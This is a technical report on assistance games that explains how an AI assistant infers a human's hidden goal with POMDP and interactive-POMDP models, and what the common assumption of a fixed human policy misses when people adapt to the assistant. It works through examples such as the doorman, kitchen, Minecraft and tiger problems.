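# Modeling a human as hidden state: what an assistant misses when the human reasons about it and changes

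## Assistance games, hidden state and the fixed-policy model

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one agent helping another. A human and an assistant, which may be a robot or a computer program, want the same outcome, but at the start only the human knows what it is. The assistant has to work out the goal from what the human does while also being of some use. Researchers have applied the model to software that guesses which folder someone is looking for, and to programs that build houses alongside a player in the video game Minecraft. Some also see it as a way to keep far more capable AI systems working toward what people want.

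Games in which one player knows something the other does not are hard to solve. A designer can simplify the problem by treating the human's way of acting as a hidden part of the environment that stays fixed while the assistant learns about it. This leaves only one decision-maker, so standard planning methods apply. But people form views about the assistant, and they change, sometimes because of its help.

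### Planning when part of the state is hidden

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) uses the doorman problem as a test. It is a small but complete example of an assistance problem. A person moves about a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold. Each square has four doors, and the person must open a door before walking through it. The assistant can save the person effort by opening the right door first.

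The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, which here means the person's square, the open door, and the thing the person has come to fetch. The *reward* is a number that scores each step; here the person loses 1 for every door they have to open themselves. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The assistant can see the square and the door, but not what the person has come to fetch. If it could see the whole state, it would face an ordinary planning problem, called a Markov decision process.

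A planning problem with one agent and some hidden state is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for such problems from operations research into AI. The agent in a POMDP cannot act on the hidden part of the state, so it acts on its *belief*, a probability distribution over what the hidden part might be. Each new observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule. Write θ for the human's goal and b(θ) for the probability that the assistant gives it. When the human takes action a in state s, the new belief is

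b′(θ) = b(θ) × π(a | s, θ) / Z

where π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a human with goal θ would do a in that situation, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the person steps left, goals that lie to the left gain probability, because people with those goals step left more often.

The factor π(a | s, θ) is the human's policy. The assistant can't learn about the human's goal from watching unless it assumes something about how people with different goals behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in the assistant's belief depends on the entire human policy, including what the person would have done with a different goal, as well as on the action they took.

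### From hidden goals to a shared game

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005) describes an early use of POMDPs for assistance, in a system that prompts people through washing their hands. Professional caregivers judged its policies useful. The goal was known, and the hidden variable, as Fern and colleagues later described it, was whether the person's responsiveness was low or high.

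Fern's group at Oregon State University treated the person's goal as the unknown, in a model they later called a hidden-goal Markov decision process. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) defines the goal as the only part of the state that the assistant cannot see, and it does not change during an episode. The definition takes the person's policy as given, along with the states and the transition rules, and does not require that policy to be good.

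In the doorman problem, with 12 graduate students as users, the assistant cut the number of actions by 51% or 55%, depending on the planning method. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the user's goal would have saved 78%. In a simulated kitchen with eight recipes, the savings were 54% and 64%. The group also replayed 810 recorded requests to open or save a file. A simulated user needed an average of 1.23 clicks to reach the right folder, compared with 1.37 for an earlier purpose-built predictor and 2.6 for the Windows default.

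Fern and colleagues also proved a limit on refusals for a restricted version in which wrong help carries no penalty and the person accepts any offer that suits their goal. If the assistant starts with all goals equally likely and always makes the offer that fits the largest share of those still possible, every refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. The number of refusals cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals, so 226 folders allow at most seven. The proof depends on the person's policy of accepting every suitable offer. If someone refused a good offer for another reason, such as to see what the assistant would do next, the assistant would permanently rule out their true goal.

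The second line of work came from Berkeley and began with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behavior, assuming they pursue it well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using this method to build helpful robots. The first is that a robot that adopts the inferred reward as its own can watch someone make coffee and end up wanting coffee itself. Giving the robot the permanent objective of maximizing the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, easily fixes this. The deeper flaw is that the method leaves no room for teaching, because it assumes the person is simply doing the task. Someone who makes coffee efficiently, as if alone, is a poor teacher. A good one would slow down, explain, and point out where the spare beans are.

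Their remedy was to make the human a player. Their assistance game consists of a set of world states; one set of actions for the human and one for the assistant; the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions; a set of possible reward parameters θ; a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ; a starting distribution over states and θ; and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. θ is drawn once, and only the human sees it. Both players know the starting distribution, see the state and each other's actions, and receive the same reward. The players act simultaneously in the 2016 game, while in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's version the human moves first in each step and the assistant responds.

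Each pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, has an expected total discounted reward, which both players want to maximize. If the human's policy is fixed, the assistant policy that achieves the highest total is the assistant's *best response* to it. The human's best response to a fixed assistant policy is defined the same way. A planner can also search for the best pair, but the result is useful only if both players follow it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming the human along with the robot is "clearly infeasible in reality". An assistant that works with real people therefore needs an assumption about what they will do.

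### The fixed-policy model

The usual assumption is that the human's policy, known or unknown, is drawn once before the interaction and does not depend on which policy the assistant adopts. This report calls that assumption the *fixed-policy model*. Under this model, an assistance game becomes a POMDP for the assistant alone, called an *assistance POMDP*.

The fixed-policy model allows the human to react to what the assistant does. In the doorman problem, a person who walks through whichever door is open is following a fixed policy, because the open door is part of the state. The assistant can also be unsure which policy the human follows and keep a belief over several. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a Minecraft assistant against one fixed model of a human builder, derived from 18 recorded episodes with five people, and point out that such a model can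 implicitly contain a mixture of builders of different skill. Real players rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. However, the fixed-policy model assumes that the human would keep following the same policy if the designer replaced the assistant with one that interprets people differently.

People do not generally follow a fixed policy, because they reason about the assistant. Fern and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves this out and takes the person to be "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". In the Berkeley game, by contrast, the human's actions "both depend on and influence" the robot's belief (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

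In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects people to ignore it would take the two staples as evidence of a real preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human made one of each, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. The human would lose 0.02 on their own items and gain 4.1 on the robot's. One of each is the better choice for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, so a sensible human who understands the robot will choose it throughout that range, violating the robot's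 assumption that people do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

People also change. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance: Evaluation, Open Problems and Extensions* (2006), an early paper from Fern's group, lists changing goals among its open problems. For example, a cook opens a bag of vegetables for a salad, notices how cold it is outside and decides to make something else. The assistant is slow to recognize the new goal because it still weighs all the earlier evidence for salad. Other people are still learning what they like. In the simulations of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), help usually improved the results of such learners, but an assistant that assumed they already knew what they liked could do worse than no assistant.

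*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a human who learns and whose preferences can differ from round to round. But the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins, so the assistant's actions can't change what the person wants. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

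### The two-goal example

A small repeated game can quantify these failures. The human's goal is A or B, each with probability one half, and in the basic version it never changes. In each round the human signals "A" or "B", and the assistant assumes that the signal matches the goal with probability 0.8, independently in each round. The assistant then does A, does B, or waits. The reward is 1 for the action that matches the goal, −1 for the other action, and 0.5 for waiting.

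The assistant does not see the payoffs. If it did, a 1 or −1 would reveal the goal after a single attempt. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show the assistant its reward, but here it can learn about the goal only from the signals.

Let b be the assistant's belief that the goal is A. Doing A has expected payoff b − (1 − b), or 2b − 1. That beats the 0.5 for waiting when b is above 0.75. By symmetry the assistant does B when b is below 0.25, and in between it waits. It starts at 0.5, and one "A" signal takes it to

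(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

which is over the line. So a single signal suffices, and acting on it has an expected payoff of 0.6.

In later rounds, only the difference between the numbers of "A" and "B" signals matters, because each "A" multiplies the odds on A by four and each "B" divides them by four.

| Lead of "A" signals over "B" signals | Belief in A | What the assistant does | Expected payoff |
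|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | waits | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | does A | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.94 | does A | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.98 | does A | 0.97 |

In the second round, the two signals agree with probability 0.68. If they disagree, the assistant's belief returns to 0.5 and it waits. Before any signals arrive, its expected payoff for the second round is 0.76. It would earn 1 per round if it knew the goal and 0.5 per round if it never acted.

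As long as the fixed-policy model holds, the assistant can play the whole game optimally by choosing the best action in each round. Its actions don't change the goal or the later signals, so it never has to give up payoff now to learn more later.

The assistant assumes that the human's signals match the goal with probability 0.8, but the true probability, q, may be lower. Acting on the first signal gives an average payoff of 2q − 1. At q = 0.7 that is 0.4, and the human would have been better off in that round with an assistant that did nothing. The assistant would still calculate its expected payoff as 0.6, because it sees no payoffs and takes 0.8 as given.

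## How fixing the human's policy turns a two-player game into a one-agent problem

Researchers use the phrase "reducing an assistance game to a POMDP" for three procedures. In the first, a single planner chooses both players' policies. In the second, the designer supplies the human's policy, and the planner chooses only the assistant's. In the third, the assistant infers the human's policy along with the goal. Each procedure leaves one decision-maker, but only the first lets the planner fit the human's behavior to the assistant's.

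### A coordinator who chooses both policies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a coordinator who sees everything except the human's goal θ. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the assistant and a *decision rule* for the human, a list with one action for each possible goal. The human takes the action listed for their goal, and the coordinator sees it and updates its belief about θ. Every pair of policies in the game has a matching coordinator policy that earns the same total reward, so the best coordinator policy yields the best pair.

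The drawback is that the coordinator has many actions to choose from. In a cooking game from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a human and a robot make either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). In each round, each of them prepares one ingredient or nothing, so each has four possible actions. A decision rule assigns one of the human's four actions to each recipe, so there are 4² = 16 rules. The coordinator picks one rule and one of the robot's four actions, which gives it 64 options. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the number as 32, but its formula yields 64. With ten recipes, the coordinator would have more than four million options.

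The coordinator's task is still easier than planning in most cooperative games with private information, where each player must also track what the others have seen and believe. Here the human has one piece of private information and the assistant has none. When each player sees things the other does not, finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, as *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes, so no algorithm can be fast in every case.

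In the kitchen, the best human policy is to make bread if the recipe is a sandwich and tomatoes if it is soup, while the robot makes something that both recipes need. The robot then knows the recipe after one round, and the pair finish in two. The human's teaching comes out of the calculation without having to be assumed.

Later papers disagree on whether the human's policy in an optimal pair depends on the assistant's belief. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the result that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and the goal. The 2016 paper states a weaker result, that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. Hadfield-Menell later wrote the human's policy as a function of the state, the assistant's belief and the goal, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe it the same way.

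A small example shows that the assistant's belief matters. Suppose there are four goals, the human can signal only "A" or "B", and the state records neither the signals nor the round. The players agree on a code: AA for goal 1, AB for goal 2, BA for goal 3 and BB for goal 4. After two signals the assistant knows the goal. A human with goal 2 sends "A" while all four goals are open, and "B" once the assistant has narrowed them to goals 1 and 2. A human who considers only the state and the goal has to choose between "A" and "B" with the same probabilities both times. Such a human can always send AA or always send BB, but any policy that sometimes produces AB also sometimes produces the other three sequences. Two signals can then identify at most two of the four goals with certainty.

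The disagreement disappears if the state contains the full record of play, as in a chat where the state is all the messages so far. Anyone who knows the human's policy can compute the assistant's belief from that record.

### A human policy supplied in advance

The assistance POMDP takes the human out of the optimization, a reduction that Shah and colleagues set out in 2020 in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. Write a_H and a_R for the actions of the human and the assistant, and T for the rule that gives the next state of the world. For a human whose policy depends on the state and the goal, the planner uses

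P(s′, a_H | s, θ, a_R) = π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

Fixing the human's policy makes the human a random process whose action probabilities depend on s and θ. The planner chooses only a_R, so in the kitchen it has four options per step instead of 64.

Suppose the designer supplies a policy in which the human cooks as if alone. Hadfield-Menell works out part of the robot's best plan. The robot starts with bread, which both recipes need. It then infers a sandwich if the human prepares more bread, and soup if the human prepares tomatoes. If the human prepares meat, the robot has to guess, and the meal can take three rounds. If the designer had supplied a policy in which the human teaches, the same algorithm would have found the two-round solution. The method finds the best response to whatever human policy it is given, but it cannot find a different human policy that would be better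 for both.

### An unknown policy in the hidden state

A designer who does not know the human's policy can list candidates and leave the assistant to work out which one it faces. Let φ stand for a candidate, and let h be the history, meaning the record of states and actions so far. Then π(a | h, θ, φ) is the probability that a human with goal θ and policy φ takes action a after h. Together θ and φ make up the human's *type*, which is everything private that bears on their choices. The human has one type throughout, and the assistant starts with a prior belief b(θ, φ) over the possibilities. After each human action it applies Bayes' rule as before, but to pairs of goal and policy:

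1. For every pair (θ, φ), find π(a | h, θ, φ), the probability which that pair gave to the action the human took.
2. Multiply this probability by the current belief b(θ, φ).
3. Divide each product by Z, the total for all pairs, so that b′(θ, φ) = b(θ, φ) × π(a | h, θ, φ) / Z.
4. Sum b′(θ, φ) over φ to get the probability of each goal, but keep the full table for the next update.

In the two-goal example, suppose half of all people send signals that match their goal with probability 0.8, and the other half signal at random. Two "A" signals change the assistant's belief like this:

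| Type | Prior | After "A" | After "A", "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, reliable signals | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| Goal A, random signals | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.212 |
| Goal B, reliable signals | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Goal B, random signals | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.212 |
| Total for goal A | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.754 |

This assistant waits after one signal, because 0.65 is below the threshold of 0.75, and acts only after two signals that agree. An assistant that was sure of the 0.8 would act after one. Two matching signals also raise the probability that the person is reliable from 0.5 to 0.58, and two conflicting ones lower it to 0.39.

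De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, use this construction for an assistant that advises people with unknown biases. In their model, a person chooses an action and then decides whether to switch to the assistant's suggestion. The better the suggestion looks to them, the more likely they are to switch. With a sensitivity parameter of 2, they switch with probability 0.88 if the suggestion looks one unit better than their own choice, and 0.12 if it looks one unit worse. Biases can distort how good an action looks, so a person may refuse advice that would help them. A refusal permanently rules out a goal in the restricted model of Fern and colleagues, while in this model it also raises the probability of any bias that would explain it.

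The assistant plans by simulating many possible futures. For each simulation, it draws one reward function and one set of biases from its belief and keeps them fixed throughout. Advice therefore scores higher if different types of people would respond to it differently, because the response helps the assistant infer the person's type. In simulated day-trip planning and stock management, an assistant that inferred biases did better than one that ignored them. Giving advice also worked better than first learning the reward and then taking over the decisions.

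The hidden state can also include a person's momentary condition. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant keeps a belief over the user's cognitive state and limits. It uses this belief to decide when to suggest an action and when to remind the user of something they observed earlier, weighing the benefit against the disruption. Similarly, in ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met. Researchers commonly give the agent a library of partner types and have it update a belief over those types during play.

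The assistant cannot tell some types of people apart by their signals. If we replace the people who signal at random with contrary people, whose signals are wrong 80% of the time, a reliable person with goal A and a contrary person with goal B send "A" equally often. The assistant's belief in goal A stays at 0.5 however many signals arrive, so it waits forever. De Peuter and Kaski point to a more general 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation cannot always separate what people want from how they are biased.

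### What a policy drawn once can express

A fixed policy can describe even someone who learns, if the policy can depend on the whole history. Someone who gives up after three wrong actions follows a rule that maps the history to their next action. So does someone who tests the assistant with a misleading signal, or who slowly finds out which food they like. The policy can also reflect a person's opinion of the assistant, as long as they form it only by watching what the assistant does. The assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allows such history-dependent policies.

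Uncertainty over several policies adds no further behavior. For each goal, the assistant can average the candidates, weighted by how probable each has become:

π̄(a | h, θ) = Σ_φ b(φ | h, θ) × π(a | h, θ, φ)

The result is a single policy that depends on the history. In the population where half the people are reliable and half signal at random, a person's first signal matches their goal with probability 0.65. If it matches, the next signal matches with probability 0.68, because the person is more likely to be reliable. A single person with those probabilities would be indistinguishable from someone drawn at random from the population. Inferring an unknown policy is therefore the same problem as solving an assistance POMDP with one human who has a memory.

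So the losses must come from elsewhere, such as the small families of policies that designers choose from in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues assumed in their theory that the human considers only the state and the goal, yet a network with memory layers predicted real builders better than one without. Its cross-entropy (lower is better) was 1.89 for people building alone and 1.99 for people with a helper, compared with 2.13 and 2.12 without memory layers. But memory makes planning harder, because the planner must include whatever the human remembers in the state. A prior can also give zero probability to the way a person really behaves, and no later evidence will correct that.

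Even with unlimited memory and a perfect prior, something would still be lost, because people may respond to the assistant's *policy* as well as to its past actions. In the paperclip example, the human moves first. A human who slightly prefers staples will make two staples if they know that the robot will make 50 of each item regardless, but one of each if they know that it will copy whatever preference they appear to have. The history is empty in both cases, so no function of the history can produce both choices.

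People can learn about an assistant's policy from instructions, other users or earlier sessions. A designer could treat earlier sessions as part of the history, but would then have to plan over all the sessions together.

### The change in return that the planner leaves out

Let J(π_H, π_R) be the expected total reward when the human follows π_H and the assistant follows π_R. Suppose people respond to an assistant policy π with the human policy H(π). A designer who replaces π with π′ changes the reward by

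J(H(π′), π′) − J(H(π), π) = [J(H(π), π′) − J(H(π), π)] + [J(H(π′), π′) − J(H(π), π′)]

The left bracket is the change that the new assistant policy causes directly, with the human's policy held fixed. A planner for an assistance POMDP maximizes this part. The right bracket is the change that comes through the human's response, which the planner leaves out.

In the two-goal example, suppose the current assistant always waits. People have no reason to signal carefully, so their signals are right 70% of the time. A designer considers a new assistant that acts on the first signal. With the human's policy fixed, the new assistant would earn only 0.4 in the first round, so the designer rejects it. But suppose people would take more care once the assistant acted on their signals, and would be right 90% of the time. The new assistant would then earn 0.8. Switching assistants changes the payoff by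 −0.1 directly, and people's response adds 0.4, so the designer has turned down an improvement of 0.3.

People's response to the assistant can also make the outcome worse than the planner predicts. If people who are right 80% of the time grow careless with an assistant that acts, and drop to 70%, the planner predicts a gain of 0.1 but the users lose 0.1.

For gradual changes, let x be a setting of the assistant's policy and y a setting of the human's. The chain rule gives

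dJ/dx = ∂J/∂x + (∂J/∂y) × (dy/dx)

and holding the human fixed deletes the last product. Let x be the probability that the assistant acts on the first signal, and suppose accuracy rises evenly from 0.7 to 0.9 as x goes from 0 to 1. The average reward is then 0.5 − 0.1x + 0.4x². It dips slightly below 0.5, recovers at x = 0.25 and climbs to 0.8. A designer who starts from waiting and tries only small changes will see the reward fall and go back, even if real people respond during the trial.

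The formula also shows that the omission does little harm when people already respond to the current assistant in the best possible way. Because both players want the same reward, ∂J/∂y is then zero for a smooth policy, so a small change in people's behavior barely affects the reward. After a large change to the assistant, people who find their new best response can only increase the reward compared with not adapting. The fixed-policy model is therefore fairly safe for fine adjustments to an assistant that its users know well. It is riskier for a new design, or for people who respond in ways that don't serve them.

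A planning algorithm can account for how the human responds to the robot's plan. The one in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works backward from the end of the game, so it has already computed what the robot would do after each human action. It uses this to calculate how much each action is worth to the human, and from that how likely the human is to choose it. The robot still has only four options in the kitchen, and the human need not be perfectly rational, but the human does have to anticipate the robot's plan. Because the probabilities of what happens next depend on that plan, the problem is no longer an ordinary POMDP.

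Two players can each respond perfectly to the other and still miss the best pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell proves this with a robot that learns from demonstrations in a place without lava and then has to work in a place that may have some. Two kinds of human differ only in whether they like lava, and each has several equally good routes to demonstrate. If the human picks among the routes at random, the robot learns nothing about lava from the choice and ignores it, so the human has no reason to choose differently. Both would do better if one route meant "lava is good" and another meant "lava is bad". A coordinator who chose both policies would find this code, but neither player can introduce it alone.

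### AssistanceZero as the best case

The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues is the strongest evidence for fixing the human's policy. The human has a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. The 11 × 10 × 10 grid allows over 20,000 actions. The reward is 1 for a correct change to a block and −1 for an incorrect one.

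A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. Early in training, most guesses about where to put a block were wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next action, and a separate tree search uses these predictions to choose a move.

The researchers tested eight models of the human. Two learned to build as efficiently as possible. Three imitated recordings of people who built alone, people who had a helper, or both. The other three each combined one of these imitators with a search for higher reward.

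| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | House complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation, with helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitation and search, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
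| Imitation and search, with helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| Imitation and search, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The models that only optimized for reward predicted people badly, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other human models. The models that only imitated people predicted them well but built too slowly. The researchers chose the model that combined search with imitation of all the recordings.

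The scores give a rough idea of how much people change when they have help. An imitator trained on people with a helper predicted such people slightly better (2.06) than one trained on people alone (2.15), though there were only nine recordings of each kind. The chosen model was less accurate for people with a helper (2.20) than for people alone (1.98), although its purpose was to train a helper. The helper in the recordings was an experienced human player, so none of these scores measures how people behave with AssistanceZero.

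In simulation, the imitation model needed 200 block actions when it built alone and 158 when AssistanceZero helped. The share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%, and the assistant contributed 27% of the house. With the human model that the researchers finally chose, AssistanceZero reduced the number of block actions from 245 to 179.

Sixteen real people then built the same house under four conditions, in varying order, after a practice round. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper scored 1.7 for helpfulness, compared with 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert. An assistant trained with a fixed model of the human can therefore help people who don't necessarily behave as that model predicts.

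The study also gave people little opportunity to respond to the assistant's policy. The blueprint fixed their goal, and each participant built only one house with each assistant. The researchers told them nothing about the assistants, not even whether they differed. Above all, participants noticed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them. A regular user could start to break a single block as an instruction to remove similar ones. The recordings used for the human model could not include that habit, because the researchers made them before the assistant existed.

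## Putting the human's beliefs about the assistant into the hidden state

People form beliefs about how their assistant works. One Minecraft player may expect AssistanceZero to generalize from each correction while another expects it to ignore corrections, and the two will correct it differently. If the assistant's hidden state includes only the person's goal and skill, the assistant cannot represent someone who acts on a mistaken belief about it, so it has to attribute their behavior to a different goal or to carelessness.

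In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) proposed the *interactive POMDP*, or I-POMDP, which adds the other agent's beliefs to the hidden state, including its beliefs about the agent doing the planning. When the assistant is the planner, the hidden state can therefore include the human's beliefs about the assistant. They designed the model for self-interested agents whose aims may conflict, so each agent has its own reward. In an assistance game, the two rewards are the same.

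### Models of the other agent, level by level

An *interactive state* pairs the physical state s with a model of the other agent, here the human. A *subintentional* model only predicts actions, for example by giving every action the same probability or by stepping through a fixed list of internal conditions. An *intentional* model ascribes beliefs and preferences to the human and predicts that they will do what is best according to those beliefs and preferences. It consists of a belief and a *frame*, which together make up the human's type. The frame contains everything besides the belief that affects the human's choices: the actions open to them, how they think the world works, what they can observe and how reliable they think it is, their reward, and how they weigh rewards over time. The goal θ of an assistance game is part of the reward, so it belongs to the frame.

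The human may have beliefs about the assistant, which has beliefs about the human, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut the chain at a chosen depth and build it from the bottom:

- A level-0 agent has beliefs about the physical world only and treats everyone else's actions as noise. Its problem is an ordinary POMDP.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about which level-0 model describes the other agent.
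- A level-2 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about models of the other agent up to level 1.

At level 1, an assistant considers only people who treat its actions as part of the environment. It needs level 2 to represent a person who has any beliefs about it. An agent of any finite level can still mispredict someone who reasons more deeply, and no agent can predict everyone because of self-reference.

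### Updating a belief about someone else's belief

The assistant cannot read the human's belief, so it has to simulate how that belief changes. Suppose it has just taken action a_R and observed o_R. For each interactive state it thought possible, it solves the human's planning problem to find the action a_H they would have chosen. It then works out how the two actions would have changed the world and what the human would have observed as a result, o_H. Last, it runs the human's belief update inside its own. Write b_H for the human's belief and f for their frame. The new belief is

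b′(s′, b_H′, f) = (1/Z) × Σ b(s, b_H, f) × P(a_H | b_H, f) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × O_R(o_R | s′, a_H, a_R) × O_H(o_H | s′, a_H, a_R)

where O_R and O_H give the probabilities of what each side observes. The sum runs over every s, b_H, a_H and o_H for which the human's own update turns b_H into b_H′. If the human is at level 1, that inner update simulates a level-0 assistant in turn, and there the recursion stops.

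The contrary people of the two-goal example, who signal wrongly 80% of the time and left the assistant waiting forever, show what this adds. Suppose they are contrary because of a mistake about the assistant: they think that an "A" signal tells it to avoid A. Once they see it do A after an "A" signal, they realize their mistake and signal like everyone else. If it waits, they learn nothing. (In the original I-POMDP an intentional agent always takes one of its best actions. The example keeps the 20% of slips.)

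After a first "A" signal, the probabilities are 0.4 for goal A with the right picture, 0.1 for goal A with the wrong one, 0.1 for goal B with the right one and 0.4 for goal B with the wrong one. The assistant's belief in goal A is still 0.5, so doing A has an average payoff of 0, while waiting has a payoff of 0.5. But doing A corrects anyone who has the wrong picture, which makes all later signals informative. The table gives the average payoff in each round for three assistants when half of all people start with the wrong picture.

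| Round | Treats contrary people as permanently contrary | Treats everyone as reliable | Models the mistake (level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Total | 2.00 | 1.92 | 2.15 |

The level-2 assistant scores half a point less in the first round but is ahead by the end of the fourth. The assistant that treats everyone as reliable also corrects people, but by accident, and it still counts the first signal as evidence even though half the people sent it under a misunderstanding.

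A designer could write the same behavior by hand as a policy with memory, in which the person signals in reverse until they have seen the assistant act. The I-POMDP derives this rule from the person's beliefs, so it can also predict their response to an assistant newer than the training data, if its model of those beliefs is right.

### The tiger problem

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi tested the idea on a standard puzzle. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that brings a penalty of 100. Listening has a penalty of 1, and the agent hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With one step left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl is not enough, but two from the same side make the agent 97% sure.

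In the two-agent version, a second agent also listens and opens doors. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so what they have heard so far no longer helps them locate it. The first agent therefore needs to know whether the second has opened a door. It may hear a creak when that happens, but creaks are only 90% accurate.

The simple approach treats the second agent as noise. If its belief about the tiger could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, there is a 10% chance that it is sure enough to open the left door and a 10% chance that it is sure enough to open the right one. The noise model uses these figures at every step. An I-POMDP revises them. After the first agent has listened once, heard a growl from the left and heard no creak, with two steps left to play, the predictions are:

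| | Second agent opens left | Listens | Opens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise model | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| I-POMDP | 0.009 | 0.966 | 0.025 |

The chance that the second agent opens a door falls from 20% to 3.4%. Part of the change comes from tracking what that agent has probably heard, and part comes from the time left, since an agent with two steps to go has more reason to keep listening than one on its last step.

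Suppose the first agent then hears a second growl from the left. Leaving creaks aside, under the noise model the tiger is on the left with probability 0.953, so opening the right door is worth 4.8 on average. With the I-POMDP's predictions, the probability is 0.967 and the door is worth 6.4, close to the 6.7 for an agent playing alone. A creak also becomes more useful, because it suggests that the tiger has moved and that the second agent, which has lost its information too, will not open a door in the next two steps.

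Over one step, the two methods get the same reward. The I-POMDP does better over two steps because it accounts for the steps remaining, and its lead grows at three, when tracking the other agent's belief starts to help. The calculation uses level 1, where the second agent has beliefs about the tiger and none about the first agent. The puzzle therefore tests how well a planner can follow what someone else knows, but not whether the planner can handle someone who misunderstands it.

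### What stays fixed

The update leaves the frame f unchanged. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that one agent's actions never directly change another agent's model, which they call *model non-manipulability*. An agent's beliefs change only through what it observes. They also assume that agents cannot observe each other's models. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) sums up the two assumptions as agents being unable to control or read each other's minds.

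Under these assumptions an assistant can demonstrate and persuade, but it cannot change what someone likes, how they make decisions or how they interpret what they see. If contrary people reverse their signals out of habit rather than belief, the habit is a fixed part of the model and no demonstration will change it.

A designer who expects a trait to change can move it from the frame into the state, sometimes without nesting. In *When not to help* (2025), the hidden state of an ordinary POMDP includes the person's engagement and whether they follow the AI's advice, and the AI decides when to give advice and when to withhold it. In *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025), a robot tracks what a person in a kitchen knows and can choose actions that update this knowledge. Neither state includes the person's beliefs about how the machine makes decisions.

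The I-POMDP also still treats the person's policy as fixed in a more basic sense. A level-1 person plans against imagined level-0 assistants, while their actual assistant is at level 2. If the designer gives that assistant a new policy, the person behaves as before until they have seen it act. The assistant is still computing a best response to a human policy with memory, drawn once, although that policy is now explained by the person's beliefs about the assistant. To include the effect of reputation, a designer has to change the prior over people's beliefs every time the assistant changes.

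### The price of nesting

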